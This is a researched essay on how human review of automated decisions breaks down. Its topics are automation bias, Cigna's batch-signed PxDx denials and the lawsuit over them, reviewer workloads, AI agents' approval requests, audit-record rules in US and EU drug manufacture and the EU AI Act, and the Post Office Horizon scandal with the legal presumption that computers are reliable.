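Choosing sceptical reviewers might not solve the problem either. The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, and they rated the practice slightly lower for ethical acceptability. As a group they disliked AI grading, yet they let harsh AI grades stand more than harsh human ones.

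The experiment was a short online survey in which each teacher completed one exercise, with no real student involved, and earned a 50-cent donation to charity for taking part. Teachers marking real students' work might check more carefully because a child's future is at stake, or less carefully because they are tired from marking many papers. If the same asymmetry exists in benefit offices, reviewers there would be worst at catching the errors that hurt claimants, but testing this would require a separate experiment with benefit officials.

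### What makes deference stronger or weaker

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. It included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and excluded conference papers, where researchers publish much of the work on how people use AI. The review is therefore a poor guide to how common the bias is, though a better guide to what affects it.

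Expertise helps but doesn't make people immune, as the very experienced radiologists showed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not, and all four involved experts doing such work. Five of the nine had recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid per task and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

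Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, since they were experts doing a familiar task. They may have differed because the experiment was designed to build their trust in the product. Reviewers can also know a lot about mammograms without knowing when a particular piece of software fails. Similarly, a benefits official with twenty years' experience may know the disability rules by heart but not know that the booking system sometimes loses phone calls.

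According to earlier research summarised by Romeo and Conti, people who are confident in their own decision also rely less on outside advice. But confidence helps only if the reviewer disagrees with the wrong output. People who are sure of themselves and know little about AI may over-rely on a model that confirms what they already think. An underwriter who is convinced that job-hoppers don't repay loans will see a refusal for Dana, the nurse who has just moved hospitals, as proof that the software works.

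How hard an output is to check also matters. Romeo and Conti cite a 2017 review which found that people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was more complex to verify. This was true even when they had only one task, so multitasking can't be the whole explanation. Time pressure may add to this excessive trust, although studies disagree.

Fixing an error also takes effort, even after someone has found it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. In many offices, agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires a phone call and a written reason, which gives even a reviewer who suspects a mistake a reason to let it go.

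### After a long run of good outputs

A more accurate system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. The attention account predicts this effect, which Romeo and Conti call paradoxical, because each correct output gives reviewers more reason to attend to something else. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and others, people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

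Parasuraman and Manzey described a feedback loop in which a person relaxes, nothing goes wrong, and they relax further. A failure should reverse this, but only if the person finds out about it. An official who wrongly refuses a claim because the record of a phone call was lost may never hear that the claimant rang, and so may still believe the system was right.

Reviewers also have little incentive to check, because checking takes a lot of time for each error it finds. If a system is right in 99 files out of 100 and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends about 17 hours to find one error. A reviewer who stopped checking after the first month would probably notice no difference at work, because the errors affect claimants the reviewer may never meet.

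Overall results can be better even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose one organisation's system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2 wrong outcomes in every 100 cases get through. A second organisation's system is wrong in only 2% of cases, but its complacent reviewers catch just 20% of the errors, so 1.6 in every 100 get through. The second organisation does slightly better because its software is more accurate, so it would be misleading to present its reviewers as the main protection.

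Reliance may also affect how well people work without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors' work at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The study compares only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

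Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The researchers stressed the limits of the study's observational design, according to the science news service Scimex. The patients before and after were different people, and they were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. If doctors came to prefer AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the examinations without AI would have found fewer even if no doctor had got worse. Workloads may also have changed.

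If the fall was real, it may have been a change in habit rather than a loss of skill in the usual sense. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The paper describes a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which could mean that doctors had got used to waiting for the software to point something out. That would be closer to an omission error, although the system was switched off at the time.

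Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls it "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. Software that repeatedly points out growths a doctor has missed could teach the doctor to see them, so the effect may depend on how people use the software. For now, skill loss is a reasonable worry where reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, but the Polish study doesn't establish it.

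### Reviewers who resist

People sometimes defer to computers and sometimes ignore their good advice, which makes the main danger harder to describe. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seem to forgive mistakes more easily when a person makes them.

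Doctors can fail to benefit from a good system too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model as well as their usual resources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual resources, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

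The trial shows that doctors left a large possible gain unused, but not necessarily that they overrode correct outputs. Some may have stubbornly rejected correct answers. But a doctor who asks a poor question may get a poor answer, so the model's score when the researchers ran it doesn't show what each doctor saw.

Reliance can also change over time. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that when Kentucky judges began to receive recommendations from a tool that estimates the risk posed by defendants, they adjusted to the recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. This would disappoint anyone who expected the tool to transform pretrial decisions, but it also shows that deference isn't inevitable for officials who have their own authority and make the same kind of decision every day. The return to old habits doesn't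 show whether the later overrides did harm, because that depends on whether the judges' decisions were better than the tool's recommendations in those cases.

People may also follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. None showed automation bias. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

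The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't find this selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If selective adherence does occur in real offices, it is worse than a simple failure to check, because the reviewer corrects errors that affect some people but not others, while a fair number of overrides suggests that the checkpoint is working.

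The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A fault made their software show wrong risk scores for some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see that the score didn't fit.

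Doctors in another real-world trial also seem to have kept their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a language model's assessments. The researchers could do little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and they found no significant difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the analysis didn't measure how doctors respond to a serious error, and doctors who barely read the chatbot's output would have produced the same result.

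### When each pattern appears

Reviewers are most likely to accept a wrong output when they see the system's answer first, have had good experiences with the system and would have to do extra work to disagree. The radiologists met the first two conditions. An official who is shown a plausible draft refusal after hundreds of correct ones also meets them, and may have to do extra work to disagree.

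Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks or has handled badly. This seems the most likely reason the child protection staff outperformed the radiologists, though the two studies differ in many other ways. But information isn't always enough. The Greek teachers had everything they needed to work out the right grade, and many still gave a grade too close to the wrong one.

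People are more likely to rely too little on a system when they have seen it make an obvious mistake or have long experience of deciding without it. The same office can also have conditions that lead people to defer to the system. An official may reject a sound fraud warning because last month's was absurd, then approve a wrong benefit calculation because past calculations were always right. A general instruction to trust the software less would help officials catch wrong calculations but lead them to reject more sound fraud warnings.

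Who leads the work may also matter. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compares teams that checked whether they could reproduce published research. Teams did worse when AI led the work than when it assisted them, but AI-assisted teams did no better than teams working without AI.

Errors that look ordinary are probably the hardest for reviewers to catch. An underwriter would question a refusal that gave an applicant's age as 140. The underwriter would have much less reason to question one that correctly says the applicant has been in her job for two months but wrongly treats that as a reason to refuse her.

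## How case volume turns review into sign-off

To question the refusal of Dana's loan, the underwriter has to open the file, read the payslips and notice that Dana moved from one hospital to another, which takes perhaps ten minutes. If the lender sends her so many files that she has thirty seconds for each, she can't do that reading, even though the lender still has an underwriter, a review screen and a policy that a person checks every referred case.

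Software produces recommendations at almost no cost, so the number of cases awaiting approval can grow tenfold while the number of reviewers stays the same.

### Seconds per case

Three numbers determine how long reviewers can spend on an average case:

**seconds per case = reviewers × hours × 3,600 ÷ cases**

"Hours" means the time each reviewer has for reviewing, excluding meetings, training and other work. Suppose the underwriter has 120 such hours a month and gets 150 files. She can spend 2,880 seconds, or 48 minutes, on each. If the lender starts advertising online and referrals rise to 3,000 a month, she has 144 seconds per file, including the time it takes to open the file and record a decision.

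An average time per file can hide very different ways of working. A reviewer with 3,000 files could skim them all, or read 720 for ten minutes each and approve the other 2,280 unread. The average is also only an upper limit on the time spent reviewing. If it is very low, it shows that nobody could have read the files properly, but a higher average isn't evidence that anyone did.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

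In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The report drew on internal company records and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

A claim reaches Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software compares the codes with Cigna's list of tests and treatments and the conditions it accepts for each. If the codes match the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

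Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors signed denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The table shows how much work 300,000 denials would involve at different review speeds, assuming a full-time doctor has 320 hours for them in two months.

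| Time per denial | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | About a third of one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | About 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | About 78 |

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the caseloads of individual doctors also suggest very short reviews. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to an internal spreadsheet. If she had spent all 320 working hours in that period on these claims, she would have averaged 9.5 seconds on each. Two colleagues handled more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims in two months. Former Cigna doctors said all of these cases were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

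### Why the reviews had to be quick

Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. At Cigna, a nurse would typically screen the claim first. Former executives said processing a denial this way could cost up to a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. Alan Muney, who led the team behind PxDx, said Cigna used to pay those claims.

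Besides speeding up reviews that doctors were already doing, PxDx let Cigna refuse claims that it had previously paid without looking at them. In 2014, for example, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out the saving, so on these figures the plan made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on each claim.

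Muney defended the system as a way to stop unnecessary and sometimes harmful care and keep costs down for everyone. He said reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Both points are reasonable, and patients do pay for wasteful tests through their premiums. But Cigna could also have denied fewer claims by continuing to pay for cheap tests and having its doctors review only the claims worth examining.

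### Cigna's defence and a blood test

Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays rather than whether the patient gets care.

The company gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. According to Cigna, a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and can then approve the denial. It says the policies already reflect the medical evidence, so the doctor doesn't have to work out the answer from scratch. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admitted using the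 process to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

If a policy covers a test for three conditions and the claim lists a fourth, a doctor may need only a few seconds to see that the codes don't match. But the patient's file may explain why the test was still a good idea.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

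His case shows that the appeal process can work, but few patients get that far. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Appeals appear to be even rarer across US health insurers. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour, cites federal data showing more than 49 million denials in 2021, of which customers appealed about 0.2%. A low appeal rate is weak evidence that the denials were right, because many people would rather pay a few hundred dollars than spend seven months arguing. The second Cigna doctor's decision suggests that a slower review doesn't guarantee a better answer.

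### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge doesn't decide who is right, as Courthouse News noted in its report on the ruling.

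The patients said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did sign the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret the wording.

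The patients lost on other points. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered the treatment. He also found that PxDx had played no part in three of the six patients' denials, including that of Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna had shown that a PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and none existed for those three.

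More than three years after the news report, the case was still far from a verdict, and neither side had tested the 1.2-second figure at trial. In April 2026, a *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, with the last brief on that question due in February 2027. In August, the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which named only two remaining plaintiffs. A separate lawsuit in Connecticut makes similar allegations.

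### Who may deny a claim, and how long it must take

The patients also relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. The section doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend on a decision or which documents they must open.

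Judge Drozd still treated time as relevant. He wrote that, on the patients' account, the algorithm was denying the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each couldn't even oversee it. So he let this legal claim continue for two of the patients. His reasoning shows that a doctor's signature isn't always enough, but an insurer whose doctors spend forty seconds on each claim couldn't tell from the ruling whether it was complying.

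Other rules govern the quality of the review. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review of a few seconds meeting that standard. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors reviewing claims under employer plans must be objective and flexible in each case, which would be difficult if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. Both were responding to a reporter's description of PxDx and had not investigated it.

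A legal minimum review time, such as three minutes, would be easier to enforce than a rule about quality. But a doctor could easily evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else, and it would waste time on denials that really are obvious. A rule about quality avoids these problems but leaves each insurer to judge how little review time will satisfy it.

Requiring a professional to decide also costs money. Judge Drozd accepted that, because of section 1367.01(e), Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets anyone or anything else decide whether care is medically necessary.

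### The claims about UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A similar dispute concerns nH Predict, software that patients say UnitedHealth used to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay. Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* summarises the lawsuit, which began in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs, who include patients' estates, allege that the insurer relied on AI tools to deny claims and ignored what the patients' own clinicians had determined. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the coverage that the US government offers mainly to older people.

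These are allegations. The judge has dismissed part of the case, and in spring 2026 the two sides were still arguing over what evidence UnitedHealth had to hand over. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker also lists a Kentucky suit against another insurer, Humana, that involves AI and Medicare Advantage.

The UnitedHealth case involves more than review speed. A reviewer could spend an hour on a patient's file and still follow the software's prediction over the treating doctor's judgement, and the capacity formula would not detect the problem. An error may also do more harm than at Cigna, because a patient who loses coverage partway through care may have to stop treatment.

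### Targets and the cost of disagreeing

Productivity targets can leave reviewers even less time than the formula suggests. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't describe any penalty for slow reviewers, but doctors whose employer counts cleared cases every month have an obvious reason to clear them.

The pressure to approve grows when overriding a recommendation takes longer than approving it. Suppose a benefits official has seven hours a day for reviewing. Approving a recommendation takes two minutes, while overriding one takes twenty because it requires a phone call and written reasons. The software is wrong in 5% of cases.

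| Cases the official must finish each day | Wrong recommendations among them | Most overrides the official has time for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 16 |
| 160 | 8 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 |

At 60 cases a day, the official can correct every error with time to spare. At 200, even an official who spots all ten errors can correct only one without missing the target or working late. The example is optimistic, because it assumes that two minutes are enough to spot an error.

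A manager who looks only at the override rate will see it fall as the target rises, and may conclude that the software has improved. If the manager then raises the target again, the official has even less time for each case.

The office could count each override as ten cases, since it takes ten times as long. That would remove the penalty for disagreeing, but an official behind on the target could then catch up by overriding sound recommendations that take little work to reject.

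### Approval requests from AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a record, drafting a letter and sending it. An office can set an agent to pause for a person's approval before certain steps. Suppose a benefits office runs 50 agents and each pauses for the same official's approval 20 times a day. The official gets 1,000 requests and, in a seven-hour day, has about 25 seconds for each.

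Companies already depend on this kind of approval. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. If AI triples the number of changes each junior engineer produces, senior engineers have a third of the time for each one unless the company gives them more hours for reviewing. The column also cites an eight-month study of a US technology company in which generative AI brought a surge in productivity along with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making.

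In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who must approve every output becomes a gate in the process, and that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". This goes a little too far if the person still stops an occasional disaster. But it explains why adding approval requests can make a system less safe, since each new request takes time and attention from the others.

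Their own study suggests that reviewing can become tedious even at low volumes. For three months, eight university tutors checked conversations between students and an AI learning assistant on a statistics course. Each had to give feedback on at least five a week, far fewer than the number of cases a Cigna medical director handles. The tutors generally found the work tolerable, but disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to look at made the task more interesting, but they still doubted its value.

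The study included only eight tutors, who read conversations afterwards rather than approving them in advance, so it provides little evidence of how many errors bored reviewers miss. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks have begun to worry about such errors, particularly where a model is right most of the time. If boredom does matter, hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem.

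Agents can also split a decision into pieces too small to judge. An official might approve a request to update a claimant's address, another to recalculate the award and a third to send the letter. Each request looks sensible on its own, but the new address may belong to a partner, and moving in with a partner can end an award. The official would then have approved all three requests without anyone asking whether the claimant should lose the money.

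An office can give its officials more time to review each request by letting agents take more steps without asking. The office loses little by letting agents look up records freely. Letting them send letters would save officials more time, but a wrong refusal could then reach a claimant before anyone in the office had read it.

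## What the record of an automated decision shows

Suppose the office keeps the approval step for letters, an official approves a wrong refusal, and the claimant appeals. Months later, the office checks the log and finds only "approved by user 41 at 10:32". This entry shows that someone logged in as user 41 pressed a button, but not why the office refused the claim.

### Four records of one decision

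To explain the refusal, the office needs to know what the system did, what was on the reviewer's screen, what the reviewer did, and why.

The record of what the system did includes the data it received, the version that was running and the output it produced. The reviewer's screen may have shown much less, such as a two-line summary of a forty-page file. A full record of the review would include the documents the reviewer opened, the time they took and any changes they made before the final click, but the log line about user 41 covers only the click. The reviewer's reasons are lost unless they write them down.

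An accurate log of the reviewer's work can still leave out the most important document. In England and Wales, prosecutors must look for material that could help the defence and hand it over. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a fraud investigation with five million documents. An AI system set to look for knowledge of the fraud may select documents containing words such as "scheme" or "fake" but miss an ordinary-looking email that would help the defendant. If the investigator reads only what the system selects, an accurate log of their reading won't include that email. To find out why the system missed it, the defence would need the investigator's instructions and the system's method of ranking documents, which its developer may treat as a trade secret.

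### What a signature means in American drug manufacture

Drug manufacturers in the United States have worked under detailed rules for electronic records since the 1990s. eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) contains the Food and Drug Administration's criteria for trusting these records as much as paper ones.

eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. "Approved by user 41 at 10:32" would not meet this requirement because it has no name or date. eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements* adds that each signature must belong to one person and that nobody else may use it. The edition of the rules from GPO (2014), the US government's publishing office, also requires companies to have written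 policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures.

The stated meaning of a signature distinguishes the person who wrote a batch record from the person who checked it, but it doesn't give the signer's reasons. If a quality manager signs "review" without reading the record, the entry is false even though it includes every element the rule requires.

Part 11 also requires a time-stamped audit trail of who or what created, changed or approved an entry. The computer must log every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. Reading a document does none of these things, so the trail can be complete without showing whether the reviewer opened anything. Part 11 therefore requires a record of the signing but not of the reviewer's reasoning.

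The FDA has also enforced these rules less strictly than their wording suggests. In 2003 it announced that it would not, for the time being, enforce several requirements, including the one for audit trails, according to *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, which sells AI software to drug makers. Manufacturers still had to keep the records that other drug rules required.

### Europe's rules for drug factories

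Annex 11 of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems in drug factories. Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should consider, depending on the risk, keeping an audit trail of important changes and deletions, and they should document the reason for each one.

The record under Annex 11 therefore includes some reasoning, but only when somebody changes something. An operator has to explain correcting a doubtful reading but not accepting it, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, as it did in the benefits office. When a specially qualified person certifies a batch of medicine for release, Annex 11 requires the system to record who they are, but not what convinced them.

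The EU is revising the annex. *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4* (2025) dates the drafts to 7 July 2025 and says comments were open for three months. By June 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had not yet reviewed them in detail, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. The work plan in GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP Guide* set a target of the last quarter of 2026, which looked ambitious given the work remaining.

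A new Annex 22, drafted by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, would add rules for AI models in uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* summarises the draft as providing for human review "where necessary". The draft said manufacturers shouldn't use generative AI for these critical tasks, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reconsidering this after industry comments. If generative AI were allowed, it would be more important to record what the system did, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and running it again wouldn't necessarily show what the operator saw.

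### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet, but it will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or creditworthiness. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

For most of these systems, Article 12 doesn't list what each log entry must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It doesn't have to include their reasons. For a system that recommends refusing benefits, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to name the reviewer, although Article 14 has separate rules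 on human oversight.

The Act also requires the provider, which develops and markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An error can go unnoticed for longer than that. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations went on for about 17 months before lawyers questioned them, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the earliest ones almost a year before then.

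### The Horizon accounts

The Post Office Horizon scandal shows what can happen when an organisation treats a computer's output as proof. In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran many of these branches as independent businesses and were responsible for the money. If Horizon calculated that a branch should have £30,000 in cash and the sub-postmaster counted £25,000, the Post Office generally treated the £5,000 difference as the sub-postmaster's debt, and sometimes as theft.

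Because of faults, Horizon showed many shortfalls that did not exist. According to Lloyd in *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, others lost everything, and some took their own lives.

Sub-postmasters could see the shortfall but not how the system had produced it. Fujitsu held fuller transaction data, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office knew about faults that sub-postmasters could not have noticed but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. Defendants who suspected a computer error had little to cite except the shortfall, which was also the evidence against them.

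Horizon had no on-screen option for disputing a shortfall, so sub-postmasters who wanted to keep trading had to accept the figure and ring a helpline. Their sign-off then counted against them. In 2007 the High Court held that Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, had to disprove accounts that he had signed. He couldn't, and the case bankrupted him. A record showing that his screen gave him no option to dispute the figures would have made his signature much weaker evidence that he agreed with them.

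In 2019 the High Court found that earlier versions of Horizon were unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data was always accurate.

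By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received a total of about £1,731 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most had never been prosecuted, but many had repaid shortfalls with their own money. The government has also ordered an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

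### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge after 2000. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate.

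In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing the section. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly, or, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it, that "the computer is always right", unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the defendant is unlikely to find evidence of a fault without access to the system.

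The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal. The article also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who blames the Law Commission for assuming that most computer errors are visible to the operator and result from what the operator typed. Horizon had faults that operators could not see and that did not result from what they typed.

It's less clear how many convictions depended on the presumption. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a website about the scandal, supports changing the presumption, but its writer knew of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted it. Castleton lost because of accounts he had signed. Under the old section 69, the Post Office might have called a Fujitsu employee to testify that Horizon worked, as it did in some trials anyway. Forcing the Post Office to disclose known faults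 would probably have helped defendants more than changing the presumption.

AI raises a further problem because a system can work exactly as intended and still be wrong. If a fraud detector correctly flags 95 people and wrongly flags five, asking whether the computer was "operating properly" won't help the court decide which group the defendant is in. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for such systems.

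### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover software that generates evidence, such as accounting programs and fraud detectors, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This boundary is hard to defend in principle, since a breathalyser also calculates its result, but it would spare prosecutors from proving in every drink-driving case that the machine worked.

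GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that in February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue of the presumption to a "logical conclusion". The next month, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption and let courts demand proof of reliability where a party could reasonably challenge the evidence. They withdrew it after the government offered to work on court rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

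Ministers had long objected that almost every criminal case uses computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could delay prosecutions. Baroness Kidron drew the opposite conclusion in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, arguing that the more common such evidence is, the less acceptable it is to leave it "above the law". Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, noted that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function. His examples came from a minister's brief summary, which doesn't show how often those courts reject computer evidence.

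The plan for court rules is more modest. Arbuthnot said it would leave the presumption in place, and Kidron called it a "quick fix". Parallel Parliament records that she also asked how someone without proper access to a system could challenge its output, which was the problem sub-postmasters had faced.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) report that it approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee had considered the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. It signed a set of rule changes the following month, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention computer evidence. More than a year after the call for evidence closed, the proposed reform was a change in procedure, and the presumption itself was still in place.

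### A sample record for one refused claim

A better record could be short. The table uses the case of the disability claimant, here called Martin, who phoned to cancel a medical consultation but whose call the booking software lost. For each field, it shows what the office could record when it wrongly refuses his claim, and what it could recover later if it hadn't kept that field.

| Field | Sample entry | Can the office reconstruct it later? |
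|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time | Claim refused, 9 March, 10:32:14 | Yes, mostly from the letter |
| Reviewer | User 41: J. Patel, decision maker | Usually, from staff records |
| System version | Recommendation software 4.2, rules updated 1 February | Only from the supplier's release history |
| Data received | "Did not attend"; "no contact"; imported 6 March | **No**, if someone has since changed the file |
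| System's output | "Refuse: missed consultation without good reason" | Only by running the same version on the same data, and perhaps not even then |
| Evidence displayed | Attendance summary and draft refusal; medical letter behind a link | **No** |
| Documents opened | None | **No** |
| Alternatives open | Refuse, ask claimant for a reason, rebook consultation | Partly, from old manuals or a saved copy of the software |
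| Reviewer's action | Approved the draft without changes | Partly, if the draft survives |
| Time spent | 38 seconds | **No** |
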